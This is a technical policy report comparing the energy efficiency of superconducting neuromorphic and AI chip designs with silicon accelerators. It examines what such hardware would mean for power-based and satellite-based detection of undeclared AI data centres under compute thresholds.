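Wang and colleagues built a core with 16 synapses in a 4 × 4 grid, using 1,050 junctions. They trained networks on an ordinary computer, then ran them on the chip in liquid helium for three small classification tasks: four-pixel images, noisy versions of those images, and a standard dataset of iris flowers. The chip's answers agreed with the software's in all three. In other tests, synapses worked at pulse rates of 36 to 46 gigahertz, and ten weight settings drifted by less than 2 percent over 20 hours. Only the six lowest of those ten met the usual 5 percent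 limit on random variation, so the usable precision is lower than 20 levels would suggest.

The efficiency figures are for a larger core that nobody has built, with 1,024 synapses in a 32 × 32 grid and about 67,500 junctions. Wang and colleagues took 387 microwatts as the power of the 4 × 4 core and scaled it up in proportion to the number of synapses, which gives 24.75 milliwatts. In their circuit simulation, one synaptic operation, in which one synapse processes one spike, took 444 picoseconds. If every synapse were busy all the time, the larger core would perform 2,306 billion synaptic operations per second, or about 93,000 billion per second per watt.

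Refrigeration greatly changes the energy comparison between superconducting and CMOS chips. Wang and colleagues assume that cooling takes 300 watts of electricity for each watt the superconducting chip dissipates, and they add 37 percent to the power of CMOS chips for data-centre overheads.

| Chip | Status of superconducting figures | Without cooling | With cooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrueNorth (CMOS, 2015) | | 400 | 292 |
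| Tianjic (CMOS, 2020) | | 649 | 474 |
| SUSHI (SFQ, 2023) | estimate, leaves out layout and wiring overheads | 32,336 | 108 |
| SPINIC, 32 × 32 | projection from the 4 × 4 core | 93,184 | 311 |
| SPINIC with ERSFQ logic | projection for a redesigned chip | 2,693,949 | 8,962 |

*Efficiency in billions of synaptic operations per second per watt, from Wang and colleagues.*

The abstract says SPINIC outperforms CMOS neuromorphic systems "by at least 144 times", but that figure is relative to Tianjic and excludes cooling. With cooling included, SPINIC would be slightly more efficient than TrueNorth and about a third less efficient than Tianjic. SUSHI, an earlier superconducting neuromorphic chip, would be less efficient than both TrueNorth and Tianjic. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (Kamal and Pedram, 2026) puts SUSHI at about 100,000 junctions, which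 makes it one of the larger superconducting logic chips.

Only very large helium plants have an overhead below the 300 that Wang and colleagues assumed, which they call deliberately exaggerated. With the LHC refrigerators' overhead of 230, SPINIC would reach about 405 billion operations per second per watt, still below Tianjic. With 1,500, a typical value for the larger laboratory coolers, it would reach 62 billion. These figures assume that the chips use all the refrigerator's capacity. One 32 × 32 core would use less than 2 percent of the capacity of a pulse-tube cooler that removes 1.5 watts and draws 5 kilowatts. That arrangement would reach about 0.5 billion operations per second per watt, roughly a thousandth of Tianjic's efficiency.

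Neuromorphic chips may also be too easy a standard for SPINIC. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per second per watt. If a multiplication and an addition together count as one synaptic operation, that is about 710 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, or 520 billion with the same 37 percent overhead. The two kinds of operation are not equivalent, because a spiking network can skip work when no spikes arrive and SPINIC's weights have only 4 to 5 bits. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that SPINIC in its present form would use less electricity than the AI chips verifiers already know.

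Most of SPINIC's heat comes from the resistors in its supply lines. Wang and colleagues calculate that this steady loss is 28 times the loss from switching at 45 gigahertz. ERSFQ logic would remove nearly all of it, so they project a 29-fold improvement in energy efficiency and a 19-fold lead over Tianjic with cooling included. The projection is physically plausible, but they have not built the ERSFQ version. As built, SPINIC would give off less than 4 percent more heat when fully busy than when idle.

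These figures exclude the room-temperature equipment that supplies the chip. SPINIC stores its weights as currents from external sources, and each synapse has three adjustable supply currents. If each current still had its own line, a 32 × 32 core would need about 3,000 lines, each conducting heat into the refrigerator. Wang and colleagues list this wiring among the obstacles to larger networks. They propose sharing lines between synapses and using on-chip circuits to hold each current steady.

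Their image-recognition projections also go far beyond the hardware. The network that classified handwritten digits with 97.48 percent accuracy ran in software and has about 435,000 weights. It would fill 425 of the projected 32 × 32 cores, which would contain nearly 29 million junctions in total.

### Manufacturing in late 2026

Larger chips require smaller junctions and wires. Johnson gives about 1 million junctions per square centimetre for an older niobium process, and his laboratory is developing one that could reach about 100 million. The new process would replace bulky wire loops with films of another superconductor. Each junction currently has a resistor beside it that increases the device's area about tenfold, and the new process would remove that resistor.

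imec uses niobium titanium nitride instead, which withstands the temperatures of ordinary chip manufacturing. In September 2026 it reported a circuit with three metal layers and a density of 3.8 million junctions per square centimetre. According to Electronics For You's *Superconducting Circuits Reach Record Density*, the smallest junctions are 150 nanometres across and the narrowest wires 30 nanometres, about a tenth of the width of conventional niobium wiring. imec makes them on the 300-millimetre wafers that modern silicon factories use. Adhimi (2026), in *Imec scales NbTiN superconducting circuits to 30nm*, calls 3.8 million a "design density", which suggests the density that the process allows rather than the size of a working processor. The reports give no measured energy for a computation.

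imec's own plans are much more ambitious. *Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400M devices/cm2* (2023) describes a process with 16 superconducting layers and about a hundred times the density announced in 2026. Rouse (2025), in *From SFQ to Quantum Sensing*, lists the same density, as 4 million junctions per square millimetre, on a slide about imec's basic components. By then imec had shown that its wires, junctions and capacitors worked electrically. The roadmap in the same presentation runs to 2030 and reaches only seven metal layers, so the 16-layer process is probably further away than that.

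Besides density, stray magnetic fields are a difficulty, because small amounts can become trapped in a chip's metal as it cools and becomes superconducting, making circuits fail. Designers cut holes in the metal to hold this trapped flux where it does less harm. Johnson reports that closely spaced metal layers can make the problem much worse, and denser processes need more layers. His laboratory is still studying how flux behaves in realistic circuits.

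Great Sky, imec's partner since December 2026, is developing analogue chips instead of digital SFQ logic. The chips represent the values in a neural network as continuously variable physical quantities. They are also optoelectronic, combining electronics with light, and use silicon transistors for programming and control.

Great Sky's founders developed the underlying science at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and imec has invested in the company. Photonics Online reports that Great Sky has tested its technology on data from a fusion reactor, working with Brookhaven National Laboratory, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and the DIII-D National Fusion Facility. The announcement gives neither the accuracy nor the energy used, with or without cooling, so it can't be used to estimate the power draw of a larger machine. An analogue chip would also complicate a compute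 threshold, because it does not carry out separate floating-point operations that a verifier could count.

### The gap between these chips and AI accelerators

The largest superconducting circuits have about a million junctions. Johnson shows one from his laboratory, a shift register, which is a long chain of identical cells that pass bits from one to the next. A shift register is useful for testing a manufacturing process but is much simpler than a processor. Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell processor has 208 billion transistors, about 200,000 times as many devices.

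The working logic chips are smaller and sparser. Yokohama's multiplier has the equivalent of about 40,000 junctions per square centimetre, roughly a hundredth of the density imec announced in 2026.

| Circuit | Switching devices | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPINIC core, as built | 1,050 junctions | Classifies very small inputs |
| Yokohama multiplier | 1,624 junctions | Multiplies numbers |
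| MANA | over 20,000 junctions | 4-bit microprocessor |
| SUSHI | about 100,000 junctions | Neuromorphic chip |
| Lincoln Laboratory shift register | about 1 million junctions | Stores and shifts bits |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 208 billion transistors | Trains and runs large AI models |

In some designs, a junction also does less useful work than a transistor. Almost every gate in conventional SFQ logic waits for a clock pulse, so signals that pass through different numbers of gates arrive at different times unless designers add storage cells to delay the faster ones. Each output can drive only one input, so every additional connection needs a splitter. *Unconventional compute methods and future challenges for superconducting digital computing*, the Berkeley Lab review, describes the lab's attempt to design a standard RISC-V processor in superconducting logic. A direct translation would have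 needed a hundred or more successive stages, compared with fewer than thirty in most of today's fastest designs. The researchers concluded that a conventional processor was probably the wrong architecture for this technology.

The gap in memory is larger. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. Even if every junction in the million-junction shift register stored one bit, the register would hold only about 125 kilobytes, less than 1/600,000 as much. Kamal and Pedram estimate that programmable SFQ memory needs 12 to 16 junctions per bit. At that rate, 80 gigabytes would need 8 to 10 trillion junctions, which would cover roughly 200 to 270 square metres at imec's 2026 density and about 2 square metres at the density imec plans.

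A superconducting processor could use conventional memory outside the coldest part of the refrigerator, and imec's roadmap includes DRAM at 77 kelvin, but the data must travel from there to the chips at 4 kelvin. Kamal and Pedram calculate that a conventional SFQ design for a small image generator would need 28 terabits per second from external memory. Their alternative design represents numbers as long random streams of bits, which reduces the traffic to 21 gigabits per second but takes longer to produce each image. They also cite earlier work in which shift-register memories limited superconducting accelerators to less than 40 percent of their peak speed.

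No superconducting chip has trained or run a large language model. Kamal and Pedram, writing in October 2026, knew of no earlier generative AI model on superconducting circuits. Their own model, which generates small images of digits, clothes and simple objects, exists only as a tested design. One version with fixed weights needs 2.8 million junctions, more than the largest superconducting circuit built so far. Versions with programmable weights would need about 31 to 75 million. Wang and colleagues suggest language models as a future use for SPINIC, but a small one with a billion 4-bit weights would need 48 to 64 billion junctions to store them all in the kind of SFQ memory Kamal and Pedram describe.

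Existing superconducting chips are therefore far below any compute threshold meant for frontier AI. The SPINIC core that Wang and colleagues built has a calculated peak of 36 billion synaptic operations per second. If each counts as two ordinary operations, it would take about 14,000 of these cores to equal one H100, and about 1.4 billion to equal the 100,000 H100-equivalents of a large AI site.

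## Design studies of superconducting AI machines

Existing superconducting chips are far below any compute threshold, so the concern that a superconducting computer might escape detection is based on projections. imec published the most prominent one in June 2024. It describes a stack of 100 circuit boards that would perform 20 exaFLOPS (20 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic. The stack would fit in a shoebox and release 1 kilowatt of heat at low temperature, which imec equates to 500 kilowatts of power at room temperature.

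Twenty exaFLOPS is equivalent to 20,000 H100s. The chips alone would draw 14 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart's rate of 130 megawatts per 100,000 chips, which covers more of the site, gives about 26 megawatts. The right figure to compare with imec's 500 kilowatts is probably between the two, because imec's figure covers refrigeration but perhaps not all the servers, storage and networks that a working site needs. At 20 megawatts, the H100s would use 40 times as much power as the superconducting stack.

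The stack would be a substantial AI computer, yet it would draw only half a megawatt, far below the roughly 10 megawatts under which searches for undeclared sites become unreliable. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. At imec's projected efficiency, a site with the computing power of 5,000 H100s would draw 125 kilowatts.

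The projection assumes that removing each watt of heat takes 500 watts of power. This is cautious for a machine of this size, since a Linde liquefier of similar capacity needs about 350. imec also modelled smaller systems and found that superconducting ones become more power-efficient than conventional ones between tens and hundreds of petaFLOPS (one petaFLOPS is one H100-equivalent). Its other figures make this plausible. A 20-petaFLOPS machine would release 1 watt of heat at 4 kelvin, which a small pulse-tube cooler drawing 5 kilowatts could remove, while 20 H100s draw 14 kilowatts.

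imec adds that commercial coolers the size of three server racks could do the cooling, but it makes this remark about the smaller systems. The full stack would need nearly 700 small pulse-tube coolers or one industrial liquefier.

Some of imec's headline figures are more favourable than the stack's own numbers. The company gives more than 100 trillion operations per second per watt, but 20 exaFLOPS divided by 500 kilowatts is 40 trillion. The higher figure probably refers to 8-bit arithmetic that skips zeros, for which imec projects 80 exaFLOPS. Malavipathirana and Perumkunnil (2025) still promise 100 times less power in *System Modeling for Advanced AI Superconducting Hardware*, an imec presentation. That reduction is two to four times the stack's advantage over the H100.

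### The energy budget behind the 1 kilowatt

Two of imec's technical papers contain enough detail for a rough check of the cold load. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a 144-square-millimetre processor chip that runs at 30 gigahertz and performs 2.45 × 10¹⁵ operations per second when 80 percent of its arithmetic units are busy. Each unit contains about 8,000 junctions, and it multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a running total.

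Their paper gives more than 400,000 units per chip, which is probably a misprint. That many units would need 3.2 billion junctions, and the chip has room for about 580 million. Roughly 50,000 units, each completing one multiplication and addition per clock tick, would be consistent with both the chip's area and its speed. If every unit were busy, 100 boards with 64 such processors each would reach 19.6 exaFLOPS, close to the projected 20.

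The energy per junction comes from Herr, Herr and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400M devices/cm²*. They calculate 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per switch, and assume that about 21 percent of the junctions switch at each clock tick in an efficient design. At that level of activity, 65 percent of the power supplied to the chip reaches the switching junctions, and the rest turns into heat in the supply network. One multiplication and addition therefore takes:

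8,000 × 0.21 × 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ J ÷ 0.65 ≈ 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ J

This counts as two operations, so 20 exaFLOPS would release about 740 watts. The projected 1 kilowatt is therefore consistent with imec's figures for its devices, but arithmetic alone would use about three quarters of it. Each board would have about 2.6 watts left for its cold memory, switches, data links and heat leaks.

The result depends heavily on the energy per switch. Malavipathirana and Perumkunnil show 0.2 attojoules, perhaps as a generic figure for larger junctions. That is about seven times the value used in this calculation. If imec's processors needed that much, the cold load would exceed 5 kilowatts, the machine would draw about 2.7 megawatts, and its advantage over H100s would fall from 40-fold to about sevenfold. The losses in the supply network are also uncertain, because Herr and colleagues calculated them for a design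 they had not built. They note that engineers still need to measure the capacitors' losses at low temperature.

Unlike the heat from a typical RSFQ chip, this design's heat would vary with its workload, which is useful for a verifier to know. The loss in the supply network stays constant while the switching loss varies with activity, so an idle arithmetic chip would release about a third as much heat as a busy one.

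### Main memory and data links

imec's design keeps its main memory, made of ordinary DRAM chips, at 77 kelvin. The chips would exchange data with the processors over fine wires, partly copper and partly superconducting. Each board would have 2 terabytes, so the stack would have 200 terabytes. Twenty thousand H100s have eight times as much.

The link to this memory is slow for such fast processors. The 64 processors on a board would share 30 terabytes per second, or about 0.47 each, while an H100 can exchange 3.35 terabytes per second with its own memory. To run at full speed, a superconducting processor would have to perform about 5,200 operations for each byte it received, compared with about 300 for an H100. The processors would sit idle much of the time unless their cold memory held most of the data they needed.

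Kundu and colleagues explored this with a mathematical performance model that they had earlier validated on conventional AI chips. In the model, 64 superconducting processors trained three GPT-type language models 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast as 64 H100s, and ran finished models 9 to 11 times as fast. But these results assume a bandwidth of 16 terabytes per second for each processor, 34 times that of the baseline link. With 0.5 terabytes per second, the simulated machine took 8.8 seconds to produce an answer from Llama-405B, a large open-weight language model, compared with 0.52 seconds at 32 terabytes per second. This 17-fold difference is larger than the projected lead over H100s, so with the baseline link the superconducting machine would probably be no faster than H100s at this task.

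A faster link would require either more wires or faster ones. The baseline has 30,000 wires per board, and reaching 16 terabytes per second per processor by adding wires alone would take about a million. Each extra wire would also let heat into the 4-kelvin section.

The memory would also draw power. If every processor continuously received 16 terabytes per second, the stack would move about 8 × 10¹⁷ bits per second. Each picojoule (10⁻¹² joules) the memory used per bit would then add about 0.8 megawatts at 77 kelvin, and cooling would raise that to 3.2 megawatts even with an ideal refrigerator. Ordinary DRAM uses several picojoules per bit, although cold DRAM should need less. With the baseline link, each picojoule per bit would add only about 0.1 megawatts. imec's power figure and its highest speeds are therefore unlikely to apply to the same machine.

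Kundu and colleagues leave a detailed power breakdown to future work and model only one board, so their results do not cover traffic between boards or with room-temperature equipment. That equipment could use more power than the processors. If storage, networks and control computers used 5 percent of the power of a 20-megawatt H100 site, they would add 1 megawatt to the stack's 0.5, and the overall power advantage would fall from 40-fold to about 13-fold.

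However, comparing peak speeds may understate what the machine could do. Kundu and colleagues' processor has only 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, but with the wide link it trains models about four times as fast, because conventional chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. A verifier who counted only peak operations would then underestimate how much training the site could complete.

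### Manufacturing yield

Holmes (2026), in *Large-scale Superconductor Electronics*, estimates what it would take to build imec's design. He leads the group that prepares the technology roadmap for cryogenic electronics at the IEEE, an engineers' association. He estimates that one board with 64 processors and 48 network units would need 1,200 chips and about 500 billion junctions. A stack of 100 such boards would therefore need 120,000 chips. By his count, the design would also require at least five new technologies, including the manufacturing process, logic, memory and power supply.

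The memory chips would be the hardest to make, with about 500 million junctions each, compared with 1 million in today's largest circuits. If manufacturers doubled the number per circuit every year, which Holmes considers challenging, they would reach 500 million in about nine years.

Yield, the share of chips that work, is another obstacle. If a single faulty junction ruined a memory chip, no more than about 1.4 junctions per billion could be faulty for half the chips to work. Spare circuits could make up for some faults, as they do in conventional memory. Poor yield would raise the machine's cost and delay it, but would hardly change the power it drew once it worked.

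### Snowcap's 25-fold claim

Snowcap Compute, a Californian start-up, expects a smaller gain but has an earlier target date. Reuters' *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* reported in June 2025 that the company expected its chips to have about 25 times the performance per watt of the best chips then available, with cooling included. Snowcap's chief science officer, Anna Herr, and chief technology officer, Quentin Herr, previously worked on imec's design, so the estimate is not independent of imec's.

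The two projections nearly agree when compared with the same generation of silicon. If the published speed of Nvidia's GB200 refers to 4-bit operations and each doubling of precision halves that speed, the GB200's 16-bit efficiency is about 1.9 trillion operations per second per watt. The projected efficiency of imec's stack is about 22 times that.

Snowcap planned to have a first basic chip by the end of 2026 and complete systems later. No reliable report of a working chip seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Trend Hunter's *Snowcap Compute Introduced Snowcap Superconductors* (2026), written with AI assistance, mentions a prototype platform and potential gains per watt, but this is weak evidence that a chip exists. In its launch statement, Snowcap claims to have solved the main engineering problems, including scaling, but gives no efficiency figure.

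One press account makes the technology sound far more efficient than physics allows. Flaherty, in *Snowcap raises $23m for super cooled computing*, suggests combining a 50-watt processor at 4.5 kelvin with a cooling system that consumes about 100 watts. The Carnot minimum for removing 50 watts at that temperature is:

50 W × (300 − 4.5) / 4.5 ≈ 3,300 W

An ideal refrigerator using 100 watts of electricity could remove only 1.5 watts of heat. One as efficient as the Large Hadron Collider's would need about 11,500 watts to cool the processor. Even with ideal cooling, the system would draw almost three times as much power as the 1,200-watt conventional chip it was meant to replace.

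Flaherty obtained the processor's power by dividing 1,200 watts by Snowcap's factor of 25. But that factor already includes cooling, so the resulting 48 watts should cover the refrigerator too. With the LHC's cooling overhead, the processor could then release only about 0.2 watts of heat. The 100 watts may also be the heat the cooler can remove. The cooler could then cool a 50-watt processor, but it would draw many kilowatts.

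### AQFP: from a hundredfold gain to a fivefold one

In *Zeptojoule Computing*, a doctoral defence at MIT, Blackburn examines how much of AQFP logic's energy advantage would remain in a complete AI machine. Blackburn starts from a hundredfold advantage over CMOS for individual devices. Blackburn's ratios probably include cooling, since Johnson's figures for AQFP arithmetic give the same ratio with cooling included.

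Blackburn modelled an array of multipliers and compared it with an identical architecture in CMOS. The superconducting version used only five times less energy, because most of its energy went to accessing main memory. Enlarging the on-chip memory buffer and matching its speed to that of the multipliers both improved the result. With such changes, the whole system used at least 15.7 times less energy than CMOS when GPT-3, a 2020 language model, processed a prompt. Blackburn thinks a rack-sized system could achieve a gain of up to 88-fold.

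A simple formula shows why the results vary so much. If superconducting parts cut energy use a hundredfold but a share *f* of the original energy stays the same, then:

overall gain = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / 100)

A fivefold gain means that 19 percent of the original energy remains, and a 15.7-fold gain means that about 5 percent does. For an 88-fold gain, the remaining share would have to be about 0.14 percent. Almost all memory access and room-temperature equipment would also have to become far more efficient, so 88 looks like an upper limit.

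The task also matters, because memory would probably take a larger share of the energy when a language model writes its answer than when it processes a prompt. The model can use each weight it reads from memory for many words of the prompt at once, but it has to read the weights again for each word it writes.

Blackburn also found that different ways of arranging the same calculation on a chip could vary almost 20-fold in energy efficiency at similar speeds. A verifier who uses a single factor to convert energy into operations may therefore get the wrong count, even for a familiar chip.

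Measurements have not yet confirmed the energy figures behind this model. Blackburn's simulation gives 0.58 × 10⁻²¹ joules per switch, but the experiment showed only that a switch used less than 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, a limit ten million times the simulated value.

### SuperNPU: faster without using much less power

SuperNPU, a 2020 design from a Japanese-led group, shows that a superconducting machine can be much faster than a conventional one without being much more efficient. To develop it, the group built a simulator from models of SFQ gates, larger circuit blocks and a complete processor, then compared the simulator's predictions with circuit layouts and small fabricated chips (Inoue 2026, *Towards Cryogenic Superconductor Classical/Quantum Computing from a Computer Architecture Perspective*).

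The first design copied the layout of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google described in 2017. It had the same 256 × 256 array of multipliers but ran at 52.6 gigahertz instead of 0.7, which raised peak speed about 75-fold. But the connection to main memory stayed at 300 gigabytes per second, so the superconducting copy had to perform more than 11,000 multiplications per byte received to keep its multipliers in use, compared with 150 for the TPU.

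The group therefore removed three quarters of the multipliers, used the space for more memory, and divided the memory into smaller blocks to shorten the distance data had to travel. In simulations of six image-recognition networks, the revised design was on average 23 times as fast as the TPU. It still stored data in shift registers, which, as Kamal and Pedram note, keep such accelerators well below their peak speed.

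SuperNPU's energy advantage nearly disappeared once the designers counted the electricity for cooling. The group's 2021 prototype of its multiplier array, a chip with 9,263 junctions, performs 382 trillion operations per second per watt at 4 kelvin. That falls to about 1.7 trillion if cooling takes 230 watts of electricity per watt of heat removed, as it does in the LHC's refrigerators. An H100 achieves 1.4 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more demanding than the prototype's, judging by the 4-bit multipliers in the group's preceding chip. The GB200 achieves about 7.4 trillion at low precision.

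The projections rest on different assumptions about logic and memory. imec assumes small junctions, an efficient supply network and very dense cold memory. SuperNPU used circuits close to what the group could make in 2020, with junctions about a micrometre across. Blackburn's fivefold result includes the large amount of energy needed to access main memory, while imec's one-kilowatt estimate seems to leave little power for this. Until someone measures a complete machine, an energy advantage of 5 to 25 times over contemporary silicon seems more plausible than 40 to 100 times, though there might be no advantage.

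### Stacking shrinks the processor but not the refrigerator

imec's stack could be so small because its chips would release so little heat. Conventional chips are hard to place on top of one another, since the heat from the inner ones has to escape through their neighbours. In imec's stack, each processor, including its share of memory and switches, would release about 0.16 watts while doing the work of about three H100s, which together release 2,100 watts. Engineers could therefore stack logic and memory chips directly and set the boards close together. This would also shorten the connections between them. imec expects later generations to put more chips in each pile and use fewer boards.

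This density does not reduce the refrigerator's size or power, which depend on how much heat it must remove and at what temperature. The 1-kilowatt cold load of imec's stack would need about one eighteenth of the capacity of one SLAC plant. Scaling up to 100,000 H100-equivalents would take five stacks and 5 kilowatts of cooling. The stacks and their refrigerator would draw 2.5 megawatts at imec's overhead, or about 1.2 megawatts if the refrigerator were as efficient as the LHC's.

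Verifiers could no longer rely on the floor area of the computer hall to estimate computing capacity. The helium plant would still be visible, but it would be much smaller than the power and cooling equipment of a silicon site, and half a megawatt of heat is common in industry.

The density could also mislead an inspector inside a declared site. Twenty thousand H100s fill many rows of racks, while a superconducting processor of equal capacity might look like a laboratory instrument attached to a helium plant. The inspector would have to know what was inside the cold vessel, because they couldn't judge its computing capacity from its size or by counting racks.

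### The same gain from ordinary silicon

Silicon may reach similar efficiency before imec's machine exists. The number of years this would take is:

years = ln(gain) / ln(yearly improvement)

Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold yearly improvement in performance per watt. At that rate, ordinary progress would take the following lengths of time to match the projected gains.

| Design | Compared with | Projected gain | Equivalent years of silicon progress |
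| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20-exaFLOPS stack | H100 | about 40 | 7.8 |
| Snowcap chips | best chips of 2025 | about 25 | 6.8 |
| AQFP multiplier array | same architecture in CMOS | 5 | 3.4 |
| AQFP system processing a GPT-3 prompt | CMOS system | at least 15.7 | 5.9 |
| AQFP rack, best case | CMOS system | up to 88 | 9.5 |

The H100 dates from 2022, so on this trend silicon would have improved about 6.5-fold by late 2026, cutting the 40-fold lead of imec's stack to about sixfold. Silicon would match the stack in about 2030, when imec's process should still lack more than half of its metal layers.

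The figure of six may be too low because part of the recent progress comes from lower-precision arithmetic. By the conversion used above, the GB200 is only about 1.3 times as efficient as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, although its 2,700 watts also cover a general-purpose processor. If 16-bit efficiency continued to improve that slowly, a 40-fold gain would take two decades or more. The stack is therefore probably 6 to 20 times as efficient as the best chips of 2026, depending largely on the precision a verifier chooses. A compute threshold that counts operations without fixing their precision would not determine which ratio applies.

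A search based on power will have to detect sites that draw less and less electricity, even if nobody builds a superconducting computer. If the threshold stays at 20,000 H100-equivalents and silicon keeps to the 1.6-fold trend, the power needed to reach it will fall from 20 megawatts to half a megawatt in about eight years. Silicon hardware is also becoming denser. Reuters reports that a single Rubin Ultra server, which Nvidia plans for 2027, should draw about 600 kilowatts, more than imec's entire stack.

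## How well satellites, thermal images and electricity records find data centres

Open research suggests that satellite images can reveal most ordinary data centres above about 10 megawatts, but few smaller ones. A search method's detection floor is the size below which it stops finding sites reliably. A 10-megawatt site can run roughly 10,000 H100s, a small fraction of what today's largest AI sites can run. More efficient hardware would do far more computing with the same power, so a site could have much more computing capacity and still be below the detection floor.

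### Clymer's satellite-image classifier

The 10-megawatt figure is based on one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). One of the smallest was a university computing cluster.

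The program missed every site below 10 megawatts, so those four must have been the only ones that small in the sample. Four is too few for a firm conclusion, because a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the smallest size the program can detect could be anywhere in that range.

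The perfect score above 10 megawatts is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites tested. It would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 25 percent if they tested ten sites, or up to about 3 percent if they tested a hundred.

They don't give a false-alarm rate either, and the usefulness of a national search would depend heavily on it. If a program wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million ordinary buildings, analysts would have 10,000 false leads. Estimates of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide range from only a few hundred to about 1,300. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellite images as a first filter and confirming the results with other methods. Baker and colleagues similarly expect images to be most useful when inspectors can visit the suspect sites.

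### Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a public survey of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, analysts usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, other organisations' databases, social media or their own earlier research, and then look for it in satellite images. They recognise a modern AI data centre by its combination of cooling units on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

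The analysts sometimes discovered data centres by looking through images. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched pictures of the area, found a large patch of cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites. In both cases they already knew roughly where to look, which is much easier than searching a whole country.

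Once they have found a site, the analysts estimate its power from its cooling equipment. They count the cooling units, measure the fans, and use a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity that the computers and networks use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI usually assumes a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 at peak.

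For example, one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 megawatts.

The estimates are usually less exact than that. Cooling products of the same size can differ from the model's prediction by up to a factor of two. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of it. But the analysts had adjusted the model to fit some of these other estimates, so errors at new sites may be larger. They expect 80 percent of their estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

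Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard data centres, which can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

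A satellite image cannot show which chips a data centre contains. The Federation of American Scientists report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted in 2024 whether analysts could determine the type of chip, the number of chips or the power consumption from such images. Epoch AI's results suggest that they were too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites. They were right about the chips, since Epoch AI usually infers the type from separate records of which company owns which chips, then divides the site's power by the power each chip needs to estimate their number.

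That last step would produce large errors for unfamiliar hardware. An analyst who assumed ordinary chips would estimate imec's projected 500-kilowatt stack at about 500 H100-equivalents instead of 20,000.

Even silicon data centres differ in how much computing they get per megawatt. Epoch AI lists an Amazon site in Indiana with 818,000 H100-equivalents on 1,037 megawatts of IT power, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis with 1,112,000 on 946 megawatts. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 times as much computing per megawatt. These figures compare chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so they don't convert exactly to 16-bit performance.

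### Coverage of the survey

Epoch AI estimated that its survey covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a figure of 15 percent for November 2025. A small group using public information and commercial images therefore roughly tripled its estimated coverage in about a year.

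Epoch AI's coverage is not a detection rate, because the survey gives priority to the largest sites, concentrates on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Some of the missing 54 percent is therefore computing capacity that Epoch AI has not looked for. But many of the sites in the survey were easy to find because their owners had announced them, and undeclared sites would be harder to find.

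The survey also provides little information about small sites. Its 96 data centres have a total power capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, an average of about 204 megawatts each. Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 megawatts are probably missing and could together hold a significant amount of computing. The FAS report likewise concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. It notes that smaller data centres may be in existing buildings or city centres and may lack the features that make large campuses recognisable.

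Equipment that analysts rely on can also be indoors for ordinary engineering reasons. According to FAS, water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and substations in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may be too. A classifier trained on American sites might therefore do worse elsewhere.

### What thermal images show

Thermal images can show whether equipment is running, which ordinary photographs usually cannot. In December 2025 the British company SatVu released a thermal satellite image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, fine enough for a large cooling unit to cover several pixels. SatVu (2025) says the heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards in the image shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant.

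SatVu gives no estimate of the mine's power draw or computing capacity. A thermal camera measures surface temperature, but the heat a cooling unit removes also depends on how much air or water passes through it. Cooling towers are especially hard to judge because much of the heat leaves as water vapour. An analyst would need a model of the equipment and the weather to convert temperature to megawatts, and SatVu does not describe one.

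The thermal image also does not distinguish bitcoin mining from AI, since both turn nearly all their electricity into heat. It is weak evidence that satellites can detect small sites, because Rockdale is the largest mine of its kind in the country, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*.

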